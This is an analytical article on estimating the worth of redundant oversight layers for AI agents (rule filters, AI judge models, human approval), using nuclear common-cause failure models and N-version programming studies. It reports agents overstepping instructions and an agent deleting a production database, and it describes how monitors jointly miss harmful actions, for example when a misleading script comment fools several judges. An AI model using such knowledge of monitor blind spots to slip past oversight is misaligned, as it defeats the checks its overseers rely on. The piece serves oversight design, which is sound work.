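# How to put a number on the value of redundant safeguards in AI oversight

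## Layered checks in AI systems and how an efficiency review judges them

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files and change records in other systems. One wrong command can do lasting damage, so firms that deploy agents put checks between the agent and the systems it works on. These often include a list of forbidden patterns, another AI model that vets each command, and a person who approves the riskier ones. Safety engineers call this use of several checks defence in depth. The checks overlap, so each stops many things another would have stopped anyway. Whether this overlap is wasteful, as it looks to anyone with a budget to cut, depends on how much more harm would get through if one check were removed and the others stayed. Reliability engineering offers ways to estimate that.

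### The checks in the order an action meets them

Layered checks usually start with rigid ones that use few resources and end with flexible ones that use more. Fokou's *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, puts fixed rules first, then a machine-learning classifier, then a separate language model, and a human last.

A rule filter compares the text of the proposed action with a list of patterns. Yang (2026) tested one with 174 patterns in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Such a filter can stop an action outright and takes almost no computation. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), another agent design, a static rule catches "delete production database" without calling a language model.

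The next check is an AI judge, a language model that receives the proposed action and returns a verdict such as allow or block, so it too can stop the action. Many stacks have a second AI judge, which adds protection if either judge can block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a different arrangement in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage, which reasons before it answers, reviews only the flagged ones. On 10,000 real tool calls, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. A second stage of this kind reduces needless interruptions, but it can't stop an action that the first stage let pass, so a firm is wrong to count it as an extra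 safeguard.

Human review can stop an action only if the action waits for the human. *ElephantBroker* has four settings: the agent proceeds, proceeds while the system logs the action for later, waits for a person's approval, or is blocked unconditionally. Logging doesn't prevent anything by itself, and neither does a later audit in which people or models read the records. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's policy that delayed review is good enough for low-risk, reversible actions, while particularly dangerous ones need blocking in real time. Some monitors can intervene partway through, such as the one in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which follows a whole session and can pause it. Pausing stops the next step but not the steps already taken.

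For the arithmetic, a *layer* is one check that can stop a harmful AI action or output by itself, and the *stack* is all the layers together. An audit may help repair damage quickly and improve the rules, but it is not a layer because it cannot stop the action or output.

### One deletion, and the terms for what can happen to it

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old test data. The agent mistakes the live customer database for a test copy and proposes a command that would delete it. (Yang cites a real case from July 2025, in which the coding service Replit deleted a user's production database.) The proposed deletion is a *demand*, meaning a harmful action or output that reaches the stack and that the stack should stop.

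The firm in this story has a rule filter, an AI judge and a human approver. The agent has put the deletion inside a script, so the command contains no forbidden pattern and the filter lets it through. That is a *miss*, and a layer's *miss rate* is the share of demands it fails to stop when tested alone. The judge reads the script and blocks it. This is a *unique catch* if no other layer would have stopped the command, and a duplicate if the human would have refused it too. If the judge and the human had also let the command through, the database would have been deleted. That would be a *joint miss*, and the *joint miss rate* is the share of demands that every layer fails to stop. A *false alarm* occurs when a layer blocks a command the user really wants, such as deleting a scratch database.

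When any layer can block an action, a harmful action gets through only if every layer misses it, but a single layer is enough to stop a harmless one. Adding a layer therefore cannot reduce false alarms. In Yang's test, two of the judges stopped 18 and 16 of 379 harmless actions. Used together, they would stop between 18 and 34, depending on how many they both stopped.

Yang's judges could also answer "review", meaning that a person should look at the action. One judge did so on 47 of 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those answers count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The right figure depends on whether anyone is there to act on the referral.

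Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that provides numbers for most of these terms. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions, approving or refusing the agent's commands. Once in each session, the experimenters swapped in a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to auto mode, the AI classifier that replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic reports two of the four counts below, and the other two follow by subtraction.

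| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier has 800 unique catches and the humans have 6. There are 110 joint misses, or 10.4% of the demands. The classifier alone would miss 116, or 11.0%. The humans were clicking through prompts in a test environment, with none of their own work at stake. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The result is therefore a fair guide to habitual approval but a poor guide to careful review, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems.

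### The multiplication argument

The case for stacking rests on a short piece of arithmetic. Take two layers that each miss 10% of demands. Out of 100 demands, the first lets 10 through. If the second layer's misses have nothing to do with the first's, it will miss 10% of those 10, which leaves one. The joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%. For any number of layers with unrelated misses,

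joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the miss rate of one layer.

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces the engineering use of redundancy to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build a dependable computer from thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. Besides making machines more dependable, redundancy let engineers calculate failure rates that no laboratory could run long enough to observe and show them to regulators, which Downer thinks mattered just as much. For example, if a part fails with probability 1 in 10,000, two independent parts fail together with probability 1 in 100 million.

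Dung and Mai (2025) apply the argument to AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the joint failure rate stays at 10%, which is ten times worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. The benefit of adding layers therefore depends on how correlated their failures are. The misses of AI checks are correlated, to a degree that varies a good deal between kinds of check.

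Leading developers nevertheless say openly that they depend on layers. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy". It names aerospace and nuclear power as models and describes defences that would all have to fail before an incident could occur. Shah and Flynn call Google DeepMind's approach "defense-in-depth". Anthropic argues that its screen for incoming content and its classifier for outgoing actions "compound". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls defence in depth a core principle of risk management. It finds that developers increasingly deploy models with input and output filters and further monitors, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. These policy statements show that the industry relies on the multiplication argument, but not how far its premise holds in any given stack.

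The main reason for layering safeguards is that no existing technique is good enough to rely on alone. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives this as the motive for using several. Fokou also argues for mixing different kinds of mechanisms, because a prompt injection (an instruction planted in a web page or file to hijack the agent) that fools a language model is unlikely to fool a pattern matcher and a fixed classifier as well.

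However, Downer lists drawbacks of redundancy that the multiplication rule leaves out. Extra parts make a system harder to understand, and whatever manages them can itself break. Backups can also fail unnoticed. In 1995 the US aviation regulator criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because its reserve slide did so little work that it could be broken for long periods, leaving the aircraft one failure from disaster. Similarly, an AI judge that has stopped blocking anything is hard to distinguish on a dashboard from one that has nothing to block. Money spread over several middling layers might also have bought one strong layer, which may be a better defence against an intelligent attacker who can probe each layer and shape an attack to pass them all.

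### What a reviewer has on record

An *efficiency review* is any organisational decision, from a formal audit to one manager's rough estimate, on whether a check is worth its cost and delay. A layer's drawbacks show up every day as model bills, waiting time and complaints about false alarms. Anthropic, for example, could report that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that, among its Teams and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more code changes. Prevented harm leaves no such record, since a database that a check saved from deletion looks the same as it did the day before.

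The logs do contain a count of blocks, but it is easy to misread. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, sees a classifier denial in about 10% of its sessions. This figure mixes catches with false alarms and doesn't show how many of the catches another layer would also have made, so it is weak support for Anthropic's claim that the classifier is useful, though the claim may be true. A layer's position distorts the count further. Once the rule filter blocks an action, the judge and the human never receive it, so later checks can look idle when the rule filter works well.

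A reviewer who finds that a layer catches few problems the other layers miss will call it redundant, a word with two meanings that have opposite implications. Schnapp's *pro redundantia* (2019) traces the everyday meaning, surplus that should be trimmed, to the Latin *redundantia*, an overflow of water or words. In engineering, Downer explains, a redundant part can do another part's work if that part fails, and the word is associated with safety.

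Both senses can apply to the same check. In Anthropic's table, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 of the commands. While the classifier works, the testers' refusals of those 137 are surplus. When it is down, the number of commands that only the testers stop rises from 6 to 143. Downer separates backups that run all the time, like the engines of an airliner, from those that sit idle until needed, like an emergency generator. AI layers are mostly of the first type. They run and cost money on every action, which makes them more exposed to cost-cutting than an idle generator.

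### The value of one layer

In words, a layer is worth the number of demands in a year, times the fall in the joint miss rate that the layer brings about, times the average loss from a miss, minus what the layer costs. In symbols,

V = D × (J₀ − J₁) × L − C

where D is annual demands, J₀ the joint miss rate of the stack without the layer, J₁ the joint miss rate with it, L the loss per miss and C the layer's yearly cost, including delay and false alarms. The bracket has a simple reading. It is the share of demands that this layer stops and all the others miss, in other words its rate of unique catches. A reviewer who gives no credit for duplicate catches is thus following the formula correctly, so long as the other layers keep working as they did when someone measured J₀.

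Suppose a firm's agent makes 200 harmful attempts a year, an invented number. The firm already runs one AI judge and is reviewing a further layer, which might be another AI judge or a rule filter. In Yang's test on 560 harmful actions, two AI judges each missed 10.5% and the rule filter missed 13.4%, counting "review" as a catch. The test used actions written for the purpose, with no attacker adapting to the layers, so these rates are specific to that mix of cases and a real firm would need its own. The results below use Yang's rates and assume that misses are unrelated.

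| Stack | Predicted joint miss rate | Predicted misses a year |
|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | 10.5% | 21.0 |
| AI judge and second AI judge | 1.1% | 2.2 |
| AI judge and rule filter | 1.4% | 2.8 |

Suppose a miss costs $50,000 and the second judge costs $60,000 a year, both figures again invented. The second judge prevents 18.8 losses, worth $940,000, so its net value is about $880,000. It would pay for itself with 1.2 unique catches a year ($60,000 divided by $50,000).

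That threshold is low enough that even a check that looks weak can come close to breaking even. The humans in Anthropic's experiment made 6 unique catches in 1,053 demands. At 200 demands a year, that rate would prevent about 1.1 losses, worth $57,000 on the invented figures, which is just short of the invented cost. If the loss per miss were $500,000, the same catch rate would be worth several times the cost of the check.

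The second judge also scores slightly better than the rule filter on the predicted figures, because its own miss rate is lower. That ranking assumes that a second AI model is as likely as a list of patterns to catch what the first model missed.

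## Models of failure from a shared cause

Multiplying miss rates gives the right answer only if the layers miss independently. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades. A reactor's spare pumps and emergency generators are often the same model, sit in similar rooms and depend on the same maintenance crew, so one bad part or one wrong instruction can disable all of them. When one cause disables several components, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. In an AI stack, the components are the oversight layers.

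In *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) reject giving duplicate safeguards either full credit or no credit when they can fail from a shared cause. Their subject is probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which estimates how often a plant will have a serious accident. Full credit hides real risks, and giving none makes it impossible to tell which safety spending is worthwhile. The standard models give partial credit, and the arithmetic is simple enough to use for AI oversight.

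### What counts as a common-cause failure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out four criteria in its 1998 guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485. An event is a common-cause failure if:

- two or more components fail, or are in such a state that they would have failed if needed;
- they fail close enough together in time to put the job they were there for in doubt;
- the failures have a single shared cause and a mechanism that links the components;
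- the failures lie within the components themselves, as the analysts have drawn their boundaries.

If the firm has two AI judges, both might allow the agent's command to delete a live customer database because they read a comment in its script that describes the database as a test copy. This event would meet all four criteria, since two layers would fail on the same demand, because of the same comment, and the fault would be in the judges. If instead the program that passes commands to the judges crashed and let everything through, neither judge would have failed in this sense. The firm should count the crash separately, as the failure of one part on which both judges depend.

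Investigators distinguish the *root cause*, which explains why a component failed, from the *coupling factor*, which explains why the same cause affected the others. In the example, the root cause is a judge's readiness to trust a comment, and the coupling factors are that both judges read the same file and, perhaps, that both run on the same model. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the five groups of causes in the NRC's failure database: faults inside the component (such as wear), design and manufacturing errors, the environment, human error, and everything else.

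### Coupling factors and their AI counterparts

NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* says the current US standard requires analysts to consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance when they decide which components could fail together. The document also mentions operating practices. The AI column in this table and the defences beside it are analogies.

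| Coupling factor | In a nuclear plant | In an AI stack | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Two pumps of one model | Two judges on one base model | A different kind of check |
| Manufacture | Parts from one faulty batch | Judges with overlapping training data | Models with separate training data |
| Maintenance | One wrong procedure for every generator | One prompt copied to every judge | Separate authors, and changes to one judge at a time |
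| Environment | Debris in the water that all the filters take in | One misleading document that every layer reads | A layer that sees the command but not the document |
| Operation | The same staff run every unit | One operator sets every threshold | Different people in charge of different layers |

Most of these defences have drawbacks. A judge that never sees the document is harder to mislead, but it also has less information about what the user wanted and may raise more false alarms. Changing one judge's prompt at a time has smaller drawbacks. If the new wording contains a mistake, the other judge still has the old wording while someone finds the mistake.

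Diversity is easy to overestimate. The NRC points out that different manufacturers may use the same design. Likewise, two safety products from different vendors may query the same base model. Even machines with different designs can share a weak part. At a US plant in 1998, both electric and steam-powered feedwater pumps failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. The NRC nevertheless advises analysts to treat the possibility of such failures as an uncertainty in the assessment rather than model the shared parts explicitly, because the data are so thin that the result would be more uncertain than useful.

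The same document accepts a similar compromise for backup diesel generators. Analysts generally leave a plant's extra generator out of the main generators' common-cause group if it differs enough to need its own reliability data. The NRC concedes that this understates the risk, since the generators may still share maintenance routines and an environment. A firm makes the same simplification when it treats a rule filter and an AI judge as independent because they use different technology. If the software truncates long commands before either layer reads them, both will miss whatever was removed.

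### The beta factor

The simplest model adds one number, the *beta factor* (β), which is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables all its duplicates.

Suppose a stack has n layers and each misses a share q of demands. A fraction β of those misses come from the shared cause. They occur on β × q of all demands, and on those demands it makes no difference how many layers there are. The remaining misses, (1 − β) × q of demands, are each layer's own. They have nothing to do with one another, so the multiplication rule applies to them. A harmful action gets through if the shared cause strikes or if every layer misses it for its own reasons:

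joint miss rate = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Take q = 0.1, close to the 10.5% of the AI judges in Yang's test, and β = 0.1, chosen for illustration. Out of 1,000 demands each layer misses 100. The shared cause accounts for 10 of these, which both layers miss. Of the first layer's other 90 misses, the second layer misses 9% for reasons of its own, or 8.1. Together that makes 18.1 per 1,000, or 0.0181. (The formula ignores a slight overlap between the two kinds of miss. Allowing for it gives 0.0182.)

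| Layers | Joint miss rate if misses are unrelated | Joint miss rate with β = 0.1 | Misses a year with β = 0.1, at 200 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 2.0 |

The joint miss rate cannot fall below βq, which here is 0.01, or two misses a year. Four layers that miss independently would let through one harmful action in 50 years. With a β of only 0.1, they let through about 100 times as many.

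On the invented figures of $50,000 per miss and $60,000 a year per layer, the third copy prevents about 1.5 losses a year, worth $74,000, which is slightly more than it costs. The fourth prevents 0.13, worth less than $7,000. If the firm's third layer also missed 10% of demands but shared no cause of failure with the first two, it would cut the joint miss rate from 0.0181 to 0.0018 and prevent 3.3 losses a year, worth $163,000. That is more than twice the value of the third copy, but an efficiency review that compares only individual miss rates would rank the two layers equal, because their miss rates are identical when each is tested alone.

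A given β also matters more when the layers are good. Shared causes produce more joint misses than coincidence roughly when β is larger than q. If better judges brought q down to 0.01 and β stayed at 0.1, two layers would have a joint miss rate of 0.0011, which is eleven times the rate predicted by multiplication, compared with less than twice at q = 0.1. Firms that improve their judges can therefore expect the multiplication rule to become less reliable, even though the system is getting safer.

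Process-safety engineers, who design emergency shutdown systems for refineries and chemical plants, often have too few failures to calculate beta. An annex to IEC 61508, the international standard for such systems, provides a checklist for estimating it. Engineers answer questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity and staff training, and their score gives a beta between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. AI developers could write a similar checklist from the coupling factors above, but its scores would be guesses until someone compared them with measured joint misses.

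### When a shared cause defeats only some of the layers

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause always defeats every layer. That is reasonable for two layers but too pessimistic for many larger stacks. If a stack has a rule filter and two judges built on the same base model, a weakness in that model may defeat both judges but leave the filter working.

The NRC's handbook for its own risk analysts, NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), still covers the beta factor, alongside two models that allow for partial failures. One is the Multiple Greek Letter model, which adds further parameters to beta. The other is the *alpha-factor model*, which works directly from counts of events. For a group of m components,

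αₖ = nₖ ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of failure events in which exactly k components failed from the same cause. So α₂ is the share of failure events that took out exactly two components.

In an invented example, investigators trace the causes of 100 miss events in a three-layer stack. The cause defeated one layer in 90 events, two in 8 and all three in 2, so the alpha factors are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. These events contain 112 individual misses (90 + 16 + 6), of which 22 came from a shared cause. A beta-factor model would treat all 22 as part of failures of all three layers, which gives β = 22/112, or about 0.20. With q = 0.1, the joint miss rate is 2.0%, or four misses a year at 200 demands a year.

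The alpha-factor model assumes total failure only for the 6 misses in the events that defeated all three layers, which gives a minimum of 6/112 × 0.1, or 0.54%. It then adds the cases in which a shared cause defeats two layers and the third misses independently, and those in which all three miss independently. The total is about 0.8%, or 1.5 misses a year. The beta-factor result is more than twice as high. Overestimating the risk is the safer error for an engineer deciding whether a plant is safe enough, but it can mislead a reviewer by making the stack look worse than it is and hiding that the rule filter still works in most of the events that defeat both judges.

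The extra detail requires finding enough events of each size to count. Both models also assume that all the components in a group are equally reliable, as Bäckström and colleagues note. AI layers often differ in reliability. In Yang's test, for example, two of the judges missed less than the rule filter did. Bäckström and colleagues describe an alternative, the basic parametric model, in which the analyst enters the probability of each combination of failures directly. It can handle unequal components but is somewhat less precise.

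### What the nuclear records show

US estimates start with the failure data that plant operators send to an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the event reports that plants file with the regulator. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory read both and pick out the common-cause failures.

When analysts count failures from a shared cause, they give partial weight to components that still work but show signs of the same problem. In one event in 2008, one of five diesel generators failed, apparently through poor maintenance, and the other four showed slight signs of the same trouble. The analysts gave each of the four a weight of 0.1. After they converted the event to fit a plant with two generators, it counted as about 0.05 of a double failure. AI developers could similarly count each "review" verdict as a partial miss, weighted by the chance that nobody acts on it, instead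 of counting them all as catches or all as misses.

In *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, Degonish (2026) estimates alpha factors for emergency diesel generators. The US records of generators failing to start contain one common-cause event and 145.4 independent failures, so α₂ for a pair of generators is 1 ÷ 146.4, or 0.0068.

A single event is very little evidence, so analysts combine it with a *prior*, a starting estimate based on common-cause failures of many types of equipment. The prior has the same weight as about 23 extra failure events, of which 0.47, or 2%, were shared. Adding these to the generator data gives 1.47 ÷ 169.3, or 0.0087.

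The table lists typical values. The generator figures are from Degonish and the pump figures from Ma and colleagues.

| Equipment and type of failure | Share of failure events that disable both of a pair |
|---|---|
| Diesel generator fails to start | 0.87% |
| Diesel generator fails to take up its load | 0.32% |
| Diesel generator fails to keep running | 0.91% |
| Electric pump fails to start, all causes | 1.07% |
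| Electric pump fails to start, design causes only | 1.52% |
| Electric pump fails to start, human causes only | 1.94% |
| Electric pump fails to start, environmental causes only | 3.47% |

Values around 1% matter when the equipment is this reliable. A diesel generator fails to start about 2.2 times in 1,000. If failures were independent, both generators in a pair would fail about 0.5 times in 100,000. On Degonish's figures, a shared cause disables both about 1.9 times in 100,000. Shared causes therefore account for four-fifths of double failures, and multiplying the individual failure rates would understate the risk of a double failure by a factor of about five.

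The values also differ between types of equipment. Ma and colleagues report that the priors for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, are two to three times the general average, while those for pumps and generators are 40–70% below it. A likely reason is that strainers side by side take in the same dirty water. If so, the closest AI counterpart is oversight layers that all read the same document.

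Degonish's main concern is how the counts were produced. Some plants test all their duplicates together, while others test one at a time. If a hidden fault has disabled both generators, separate tests give two chances to record it, while a joint test gives one. Most event records don't include the testing scheme, so analysts have to assume one. The same generator events yield an α₂ from 0.0057 to 0.0145, depending on that assumption and on which version of the formula the estimate is for.

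These estimates use many years of pooled data. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses US events from 2006 to 2020, and the laboratory now works with a rolling 15-year window that it updates every five years. Even 15 years can be too short to record enough failures. Only five US plants of the relevant type have two or more steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps. In 15 years, those pumps had no common-cause failures and at most one independent failure of each type, so the official estimates for them are almost identical to the prior.

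Such gaps are likely to become more common. Ma and colleagues count 405 common-cause events at US nuclear plants from 1997 to 2020, including 69 in which every component in the group failed completely. The rate fell from 32.8 events a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 in 2017–2020. Analysts therefore have fewer new events to count, and Ma and colleagues think a new method may be necessary.

### What carries over to AI

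The structure of the models carries over well to AI oversight. If a stack's layers share a cause of failure, its joint miss rate has a floor that adding more copies can't lower. Looking for coupling factors before calculating anything is just as useful.

When one component fails, its duplicate is more likely to have failed too, because the two may share the cause. In the example with q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, a layer misses 10% of all demands but 18% of those that the other layer has missed. US nuclear plants must therefore follow up on the remaining emergency generator within 24 hours of finding one inoperable. Bäckström and colleagues describe risk-monitoring software that assumes a possible shared cause until someone records a successful test of the related components. An AI firm that discovers a miss can test its other layers by running the missed case through each of them, which takes almost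 no effort.

Nuclear engineers also leave dependence on a shared component out of these models. If a single digital controller runs several pumps, its failure stops all of them, and Ma and colleagues say analysts should represent that link explicitly instead of including it in an alpha factor. The AI equivalent is an outage at a model provider that serves both judges. If the stack lets actions through when a judge doesn't respond, the outage disables both layers, and the provider's uptime record is a better guide to how often this happens than any beta factor.

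The nuclear values should not be used for AI, and they are probably too low for it. Pumps wear out, usually one at a time, and in the US data the priors for shared failure from faults inside the component are about 50% below the general average. Software does not wear out. It fails because of design, inputs and human decisions. In the nuclear data, design and environmental causes are more likely than average to disable several components, although human causes are slightly less so. Two identical copies of an ordinary program will fail on the same inputs, so beta is 1. Two copies of an AI judge may disagree because their outputs can vary from one run to the next, but this makes them only weakly independent. Even the nuclear industry has no settled values for software. In fiscal year 2024, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating records could provide them for digital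 controls, and the work was still under way in 2026.

An AI judge also fails differently from a generator. A generator that won't start stays out of action until someone repairs it, and an engineer can usually find the cause. A judge that misses one command may stop the next, and often nobody can say why it missed the first. Two judges may also miss the same case because it is hard. Developers can't sort the misses by cause, so they have to infer beta from how often the layers miss together.

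AI developers can't pool 15 years of data either, because they replace their models every few months and a new base model can change both q and β. There also appears to be no public AI counterpart to the NRC's database. Collections such as the AI Incident Database draw largely on news reports, which describe the harm but rarely record which checks ran and which missed. To estimate β from incidents, a developer would also need data on the many cases in which one layer missed an action and another caught it, which seldom make the news.

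AI developers can create demands whenever they like, which gives them a large advantage over plant operators. A plant can't start its generators thousands of times to see how often both fail, and Degonish's data contain six common-cause events for diesel generators in 15 years. A test with 560 harmful actions, the size of Yang's, would produce about ten joint misses if the joint miss rate were 1.8%. Every layer can judge every case, which removes the doubt about testing schemes. A firm would have to repeat the test whenever its models, prompts or mix of cases changed.

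## Why separately built checks miss the same cases

In the beta-factor model, joint misses come from a link between the layers, such as a shared base model or a copied prompt. Unlinked checks can also miss the same cases, because some cases are hard for almost every check. Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. Engineers expected very high reliability because they assumed that separately written programs would fail on different inputs.

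### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote versions of an anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs for an input differed from a reference program's.

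The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. The Irvine version failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures.

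About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved two or more versions. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults.

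Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment with only one identical pair among its 82 faults.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their versions had failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment (though they conceded that its inputs may have been unusually hard). A NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a development method close to the one the critics favoured, had also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson added that it did not matter how many of the 82 faults were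 identical, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Two AI judges may likewise miss the same command for unrelated reasons, which does as much harm as if they had missed it for the same reason.

The reply is convincing about independence, but redundancy still reduced the average failure rate in the experiment, from 0.0007 for single versions to 0.00004 for groups of three that voted. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain that people often cite the experiment as evidence against using several versions without mentioning this reduction. They also warn about averages, because some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

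### Language models as the programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. When those 48 were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

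Much of the overlap came from a single error in geometry. The specification refers to the smallest circle that can contain three points, but many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The error appeared in programs in all three languages and from several companies' tools. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the languages differed and both programs had failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

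Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the worst result from 10,469 to 419. The worst groups probably failed that often because at least two of their three members had made the circle error.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an essay on AI models that write, defend and attack the same software, cites a second paper as another repeat, but that study had a different design. For it, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, asked 12 language models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest.

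Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The table shows the improvement from groups of three as a share of what they would have gained if their programs failed independently.

| How the three programs were chosen | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All in one programming language | 37% |
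| In at least two languages | 44% |
| All from one style of prompt | 41% |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 44% |

Using a different model therefore made far more difference than rewording the prompt. Even so, the most reliable pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, lower than the 0.98 of the better model alone. Reading the code also revealed more shared mistakes than the test results had. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from the same mistake.

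This is a reason for a firm choosing a second AI judge to try another model before another prompt. The evidence is indirect because judging an action is a different task from writing a program, and most of the 12 models were small. The joint failures are more relevant to oversight than the gains from voting, because a majority can outvote the one program that is right, whereas in an oversight stack a single layer that recognises a harmful action can block it.

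Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that when they calculated the results expected under independence, they ignored differences in difficulty between tests of the same type. These differences are enough to make programs fail together, even if the programs' authors have nothing in common.

### How difficulty produces joint misses

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics of shared failures in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Applied to oversight, their model starts with all the checks that a development process might produce. The *difficulty* of a harmful action x, written θ(x), is the share of those checks that would miss it. A deletion command in plain view might have a difficulty near zero, but the difficulty is higher if the agent has hidden the command in a script that describes the database as a test copy.

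Now take two checks from that process, built separately. For any one action, whether the first check misses it has no effect on whether the second does, so both miss it with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The joint miss rate is the average of this square over all the demands that reach the stack. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

joint miss rate = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

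The first term is the result of the multiplication rule. Variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise, the multiplication rule underestimates the chance that both checks miss the same case, however carefully the firm has kept them apart.

Suppose half of all demands are easy, with a difficulty of 0.01, and half are hard, with a difficulty of 0.19. The mean is 0.10, so each check has a miss rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 demands, the first check misses 5 of the 500 easy ones and 95 of the 500 hard ones. The second check then misses 1% of those 5 and 19% of those 95, which comes to 18.1. The joint miss rate is therefore 0.0181, whereas multiplying the two miss rates would give 0.01. The formula gives the same result. Each difficulty is 0.09 from the mean, so the variance is 0.0081, and adding that to the squared mean of 0.01 gives 0.0181.

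The second check is as good as the first and shares no flaw with it. It still does worse on the cases the first check missed than it does overall, because 95% of the missed cases are hard.

The effect is much larger when nearly all the difficulty lies in a few cases. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, all failures fall within the same 1% of demands. One program fails on 0.58% of all demands, and both programs in a pair fail together on 0.37%. Adding the second program therefore prevents only about a third of the failures, and the pair fails about 110 times as often as multiplying the two failure rates would predict.

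The formula gives the average for pairs from one process, and a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that engineers could measure difficulty on a new project, because they would need many separately written programs to run on each case. That is less of an obstacle for AI checks. A firm can give the same test cases to a dozen models and record what share of the models miss each case, although the result will depend on which models it picks.

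### Why results for pairs don't settle the value of a third layer

The beta-factor model gave the same joint miss rate, 0.0181, for two layers with q = 0.1 and β = 0.1. A firm that tested two layers and measured this rate could not tell which model was right. With a third layer, the models predict different rates.

In the difficulty model, the probability that three checks all miss an action is θ(x)³, which averages (0.01³ + 0.19³) ÷ 2, or 0.0034. The beta-factor model gives 0.0107, about three times as much.

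| Layers | Unrelated misses | Half the cases easy, half hard | Beta factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0034 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.0101 |

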